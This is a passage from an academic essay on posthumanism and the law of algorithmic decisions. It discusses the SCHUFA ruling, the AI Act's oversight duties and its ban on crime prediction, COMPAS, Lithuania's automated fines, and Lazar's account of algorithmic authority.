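Both rulings partly support the posthumanist reply. In SCHUFA, a bank had refused a loan, but the judges looked beyond it to a company earlier in the chain because of how the two companies' work fitted together. However, they did not need to treat the software as an agent. The duties fell on the "controller", which the GDPR defines as the person or body that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A lawyer looking for the controller therefore has to ask about purposes, which Kalpokas made less central when he replaced "assemblage" with "agglomeration".

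Neither ruling awarded anyone damages. Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers compensation, allows a person to claim her whole loss from any one of the controllers or processors responsible for it. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them. This is a practical answer to shared responsibility because the injured person does not have to work out how much each company contributed.

The SCHUFA ruling also bears on Brensing's responsibility gaps. The agency could say that the lender had made the decision, while the lender could not explain the score. Both were already legal persons, and a third legal person would have given them another party to blame. Existing law has more difficulty with a system that causes harm no company could have foreseen. Article 22 is also limited because "draws strongly" is a vague test. If a bank's staff consider a score alongside payslips and sometimes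 overrule it, the agency may be able to argue that it did not make the decision.

### Krištofík's proposal for EU law

Krištofík (2026), a legal scholar at Masaryk University in Czechia, uses posthumanism to interpret the AI Act in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He criticises the "human-centric" approach of both the Act and the expert group whose guidelines informed it. The group gave human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status". Krištofík objects that this sets humans against machines and treats one kind of person, the rational, property-owning individual, as representative of everyone. He cites John Williams's work on autonomous weapons, which shows how debates about "meaningful human control" can leave out the people living under the drones.

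Krištofík proposes an "ontocentric" jurisprudence, centred on being in general. He combines Luciano Floridi's information ethics, in which everything with informational properties has equal and inherent value, with Rosi Braidotti's critical posthumanism, and sees Spinoza's influence in both. He wants to keep dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights, and argues that the law would protect them better if it also protected the networks on which people depend, including the natural environment. He expressly sets aside the question of legal personhood for AI.

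Krištofík's reading of Article 14 is the most practical part of his proposal. The Article requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and, where necessary, stop them. He doubts that anyone can exercise meaningful control by approving outputs at a single point. He would interpret oversight as a continuing duty across the whole assemblage. This would involve transparency from developers, regular monitoring and a shared understanding of the system among those who build and use it. He likewise treats explainability as a way for everyone affected to take part in governing a system.

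Krištofík supports this with a study by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella. He says it found that accountability improves when courts fully incorporate AI into their work instead of treating it as an outside tool. But courts already have to give reasons and hear appeals, so the finding may not apply to a private lender.

Krištofík's measures are sensible, and all of them place duties on people and organisations. A regulator could adopt every one without believing that a database has inherent value. That belief also makes some conflicts harder to resolve. If a woman asks a company to delete her record, somebody has to explain why her wish outweighs the record's continued existence, and the obvious explanation is that she is a person. Krištofík could answer that he rejects only a ranking fixed in advance and that human dignity may still prevail in a particular case, but he would then need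 to explain why it prevails.

Making accountability collective is also risky, because a person affected by a decision cannot get an explanation from an assemblage. CK won a right to have a named company explain a particular result, and would be worse off trading it for a say in how society governs credit scoring. Krištofík does not propose this trade, and his proposal works better as an addition to the individual right. Regulators who monitored the whole chain might discover that a scoring system was turning down most applicants from one district, which no applicant could learn from the explanation of her own refusal.

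## What efficient automated decisions do to rights and legitimacy

"Dis-imagining Rights, Legitimacy, and the Foundations of Politics" compares current practice with provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A regulator who found that a scoring system was turning down most people in a district would still need a legal standard for judging it. Kalpokas then considers legitimacy, which makes power rightful and not merely effective, and finds emerging divisions between electorates, public authorities and code.

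According to Žekevičius, Kalpokas argues that algorithms used to prevent crime often conflict with the presumption of innocence, and that people enclosed in personalised "cocoons" of experience find it harder to agree on anything as a community. Kalpokas therefore doubts that law, as traditionally understood, can regulate algorithmic governance. The connection seems to be that prediction weakens criminal law's requirement that a person first do something, and personalisation weakens the public's ability to settle on common rules, which lawmaking needs.

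Kalpokas appeals to human rights, but he thinks that anyone who accepts posthumanism can no longer reasonably rely on a rights-based assessment. He uses the two documents to show that familiar assumptions have become questionable. He can therefore point out that a practice conflicts with a right, but he needs another reason to say that the practice should stop. A police chief who likes predictive software could agree that it conflicts with a right and conclude that the right is out of date.

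### Prediction and the presumption of innocence

Both documents grant the presumption of innocence to people charged with an offence. Suppose police software puts Tomas, who is nineteen, on a watch list because of his age, his address and his friends, and officers then stop him every week. Nobody has charged him, so no court can acquit him. On a narrow reading, the presumption does not protect him yet.

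Sommerer (2018), in *The presumption of innocence's Janus head in data driven government*, argues for a broader reading of the presumption of innocence that would bind governments before trial as well as during it. She wants a uniform standard of certainty for algorithmic risk assessments that lead to measures such as pre-trial detention, and a debate about how many false positives society will accept.

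That number can be large even when the software is good. Imagine 1,000 defendants awaiting trial, of whom 50 would commit a serious offence if released. A program that classifies 90% of each group correctly flags 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the 950 who would not. Of the 140 people flagged, 32% would commit a serious offence. A judge who detained all 140 would be locking people up on a probability that no court could accept as proof of guilt.

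Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2023), in *The Rule of Law and Technology in the Public Sector*, describes the questionnaire behind COMPAS, the reoffending program used in American courts. It covers earlier arrests, who raised the defendant and how often he was bored. The program wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld its use in a case that ended in a six-year prison sentence, even though the company kept secret how it weighted the factors. The judges reasoned that the score was only one tool and that a court could reject any part of it. Loomis had already been convicted, so his case concerned due process. The conflict Kalpokas describes is sharper for Tomas, or for someone awaiting a bail decision.

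### What the AI Act bans

The European Union has since legislated on this point. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone) or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and states that people should always be judged on their actual behaviour. Legislators thus agreed with Kalpokas about the conflict and addressed it with an ordinary law, which counts against his doubt that law can cope.

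But the ban is narrow. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban protects Tomas if he is on the list only because of his age, address and friends. But if a witness saw him leaving a burgled shop, the police may use software to help them assess whether he was involved. The ban also allows a program that predicts burglaries on his street without assessing any individual, and officers might then stop him just as often.

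Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act would prohibit a European version of COMPAS, because much depends on the word "solely". A conviction is a verifiable fact, but a program that uses old convictions to estimate the risk of future crime is still profiling, and the old offence is not the one it predicts. The Act treats systems that do not rely solely on profiling as high-risk, so police may use them subject to duties such as human oversight and record-keeping.

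The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, a company that breaks it has risked a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the original Act, the duties for high-risk systems such as these were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the ban on crime prediction unchanged.

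### The loss of common ground

Kalpokas calls the political effect of personalisation "dis-imagined communities". The phrase appears to play on the historian Benedict Anderson's description of nations as "imagined communities", whose members think of themselves as one people even though most of them never meet. Anderson thought newspapers helped create this feeling, because each reader knew that thousands of strangers were reading the same page that morning. Someone scrolling through a personalised feed can't assume that others are seeing the same things.

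People sorted by prediction may not know which group they are in. *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives*, which draws on digital border controls, calls such groups "clusters", shifting patterns extracted from disaggregated data, and finds that they defy stable collective representation. For example, if a lender groups people who apply for loans after midnight and have moved house twice, nobody can speak for them as a trade union speaks for nurses, because none of them knows the group exists.

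This supports a modest version of Kalpokas's claim, that people governed by prediction have trouble noticing shared grievances. It doesn't show that they can no longer agree on common rules. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, well over a decade after personalised feeds became part of everyday life. To show that personalisation has made political agreement harder in general, researchers would have to separate its effect from older causes of division, such as class, region and religion.

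### Lithuania's automated fines

Lithuania, Kalpokas's own country, is a test of what automation achieves without prediction. Paužaitė-Kulvinskienė and Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2025), in *Regulating Automation*, describe its "automated administrative orders". An administrative order is an offer to settle a minor offence. Whoever accepts it pays half the minimum fine, or the full minimum for a repeat offence, and the case ends. Lithuania introduced administrative orders in 2011, partly because people who appealed against traffic penalties usually disputed the size of the fine, not the offence. Since January 2019, software has been able to issue them.

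Suppose a roadside camera records Rasa's car speeding. The state's Register of Administrative Offences generates a report with her details, the time and place, the rule she allegedly broke and the institution responsible. No official reviews or signs it. Rasa has thirty days to pay from the day the report is sent.

She cannot appeal against the order. If she disagrees with it, she can let it lapse by not paying. The case then goes to an official, who examines it and issues a decision that she can challenge in court. A human therefore judges her case only if she doesn't pay.

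If the minimum fine is 40 euros, the discounted offer costs her 20. If she contests the case and loses, she will ordinarily pay at least 40. Even if her time is worth nothing, contesting saves her money on average only when her chance of winning is better than one in two. The discount therefore nudges her towards paying. Some people with a fair case will pay to be rid of it, so a low number of contested orders would not prove that the software rarely makes mistakes.

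The system saves work. Lithuania recorded 630,000 speeding offences in the first eleven months of 2023, almost 40,000 more than in the same period of 2022, and Paužaitė-Kulvinskienė and Strikaitė-Latušinskaja conclude that staff could never have processed so many cases by hand. But they also attribute the sharp rise in recorded offences to the spread of detection systems, so part of the workload comes from automation itself. Only accident figures could show whether the roads are safer. Finding out how accurate the orders are would require checking a random sample, including orders that people had paid.

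Legislators have extended the method to late or incorrect tax declarations, from May 2023, and to companies that fail to file their accounts properly, from July 2024. The tax inspectorate did not have the staff to pursue everyone who missed a deadline. Paužaitė-Kulvinskienė and Strikaitė-Latušinskaja explain that automation is for offences that are typically clear and indisputable, such as speeding or missing a deadline. But the 2019 list also included using the wrong child seat for a child's height and weight, and causing dangerous situations on the road, which are harder to establish from a picture. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja also notes, as she did in earlier work with Paužaitė-Kulvinskienė, that the algorithm cannot check whether some of the legal conditions for an order are met.

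She also worries about accountability. A police officer who issues a discriminatory order may face a fine or dismissal, whereas the software, as Strikaitė-Latušinskaja puts it, "has the rights of a police officer but no obligations". She would leave the final decision to an officer. In the 2025 article, she and Paužaitė-Kulvinskienė doubt that a review after the event is enough. They cite a 2020 European Parliament resolution that called for meaningful human intervention, though they acknowledge that it is not binding. They also suggest that the AI Act might class the orders as high-risk. But according to the Act's preamble, the definition of an AI system should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so these orders may fall outside the Act.

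Rasa's case does not depend on a forecast. Parliament published the rule, the same limit applied to every driver of an ordinary car on that road, and she could have read her speedometer. In Hildebrandt's terms, her case is code-driven rather than data-driven. Lithuania has removed officials from routine cases without moving from law to predictive governance, so Kalpokas's point about the presumption of innocence applies much less here. Rasa can still make the state prove what she did. She would be closer to Tomas's position if the police used her driving history to decide whether to watch her.

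The orders also show why efficiency and legitimacy need separate arguments. A private company could run the same cameras as accurately and collect the money as cheaply. Lithuania's claim to act rightfully rests instead on the facts that an elected parliament listed the offences and that anyone who refuses to pay can eventually reach a judge.

### Lazar on justifying algorithmic power

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, offers a general way to make this distinction. Lazar, a political philosopher, studies "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines and online marketplaces. He asks what their operators use power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Good results bear only on the first question. If a ruler decides wisely but nobody can hold him to account, his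 subjects still risk wrongful interference, are not his equals, and do not govern themselves.

Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, shows how the answers can diverge. Lazar finds that its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable. He still thinks it lacks the authority to govern, because the company created it by a unilateral decision. Authority, in his view, must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. (He reserves the word "legitimacy" for proper procedure, while Kalpokas's question about legitimacy takes in authority as well.)

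Most theories of authority are about when a state may make laws and force people to obey them. Lazar tests them with an imaginary online world, Pre-Emptopolis, where the designers have removed every forbidden option. Nobody there can steal or send a banned message, so laws against doing so, and a duty to obey them, are unnecessary. The inhabitants could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide which messages to ban. Lazar concludes that authority is a right to govern, and that the right to coerce is only one part of it.

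He calls law's publicity and its openness to disobedience "accidental virtues" because they follow from law's dependence on willing compliance. People who break a law openly can invite others to join them. Law can also leave matters unaddressed that a platform's design has to settle. A city council need not have a view on how neighbours gossip, but a platform's designers must decide whether to allow anonymous messages and whose posts appear first. People on the platform act only through means the designers supplied, and Lazar thinks this makes it hard for a platform to claim neutrality.

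Lazar and Kalpokas agree that algorithmic power strains political ideas built around law. Lazar believes democratic institutions can still justify this power, and even that people need it to protect them from one another online. He points out that identifiable people control these systems, unlike a language or a custom, which nobody can change at will. For example, Mark Zuckerberg could decide to alter Facebook's news feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts, so lawmakers who want the feed changed know whom to address.

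Kalpokas's doubt applies most directly to the community that is supposed to authorise these systems. If its members no longer share enough to agree, Lazar's standard may be correct but unattainable, and Lazar says that algorithmic intermediaries fragment people and undermine collective action. The Lithuanian orders suggest that a national parliament can still authorise a system of its own. Authorising a platform with users in a hundred countries is harder because those users have no common parliament. We can still use a standard that nobody meets to identify what is missing, and Kalpokas loses part of this ability when he sets rights-based assessment aside.

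Lazar and Kalpokas also define governance differently. For Lazar, blocking a copyright infringement is governing because it enforces a norm, but showing someone a targeted advertisement is only influence. Kalpokas's "algorithmic governance" covers both. Much of what Kalpokas describes might therefore need no democratic mandate on Lazar's account, although it could still be wrong for other reasons.

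### Love as a remedy

Kalpokas looks for an answer outside institutions. In his closing manifesto, he argues that treating people as resources has tilted the balance between humans and their surroundings in favour of the digital and the platform economy. After rejecting some "false leads", he turns to love to restore care and repair that balance. Žekevičius explains that this means love for people's surroundings as well as for people. Kalpokas considers it perhaps the only truly radical act in a desensitised world, and he wants future writers of algorithms to start from love rather than the logic of optimisation.

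A programmer who cared about the nurse applying for a loan after a late shift might have the software ask why she was applying at one in the morning before it raised the price. That would slow the lender down and perhaps reduce its profit. Žekevičius therefore doubts that private corporations would want such software, unless someone found a way to make money from love and the other parts of human contact that business has not yet absorbed. He suggests that the Vatican might be interested. Companies have since partly met his condition by selling AI companions, though Kalpokas probably did not have simulated affection in mind.

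Kalpokas's text allows a partial reply. He calls love "the closest thing to an emancipatory strategy available", a modest claim that doesn't predict companies will adopt it. He also sees commodification as part of the problem. He can therefore agree that a firm devoted to profit will not write loving software, and say that this is why people must stop treating one another as resources. Public bodies, cooperatives and volunteers also write software, and they have less reason to extract money from the nurse. But this reply gives the owners of the largest platforms no reason to change unless customers or legislators force them to.

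Love would not settle whether the decision was legitimate either. One caring designer might refuse the nurse a loan to keep her out of debt, while another might grant it because he trusts her to manage her own life. In either case, she would still be entitled to ask who gave the designer the authority to decide.
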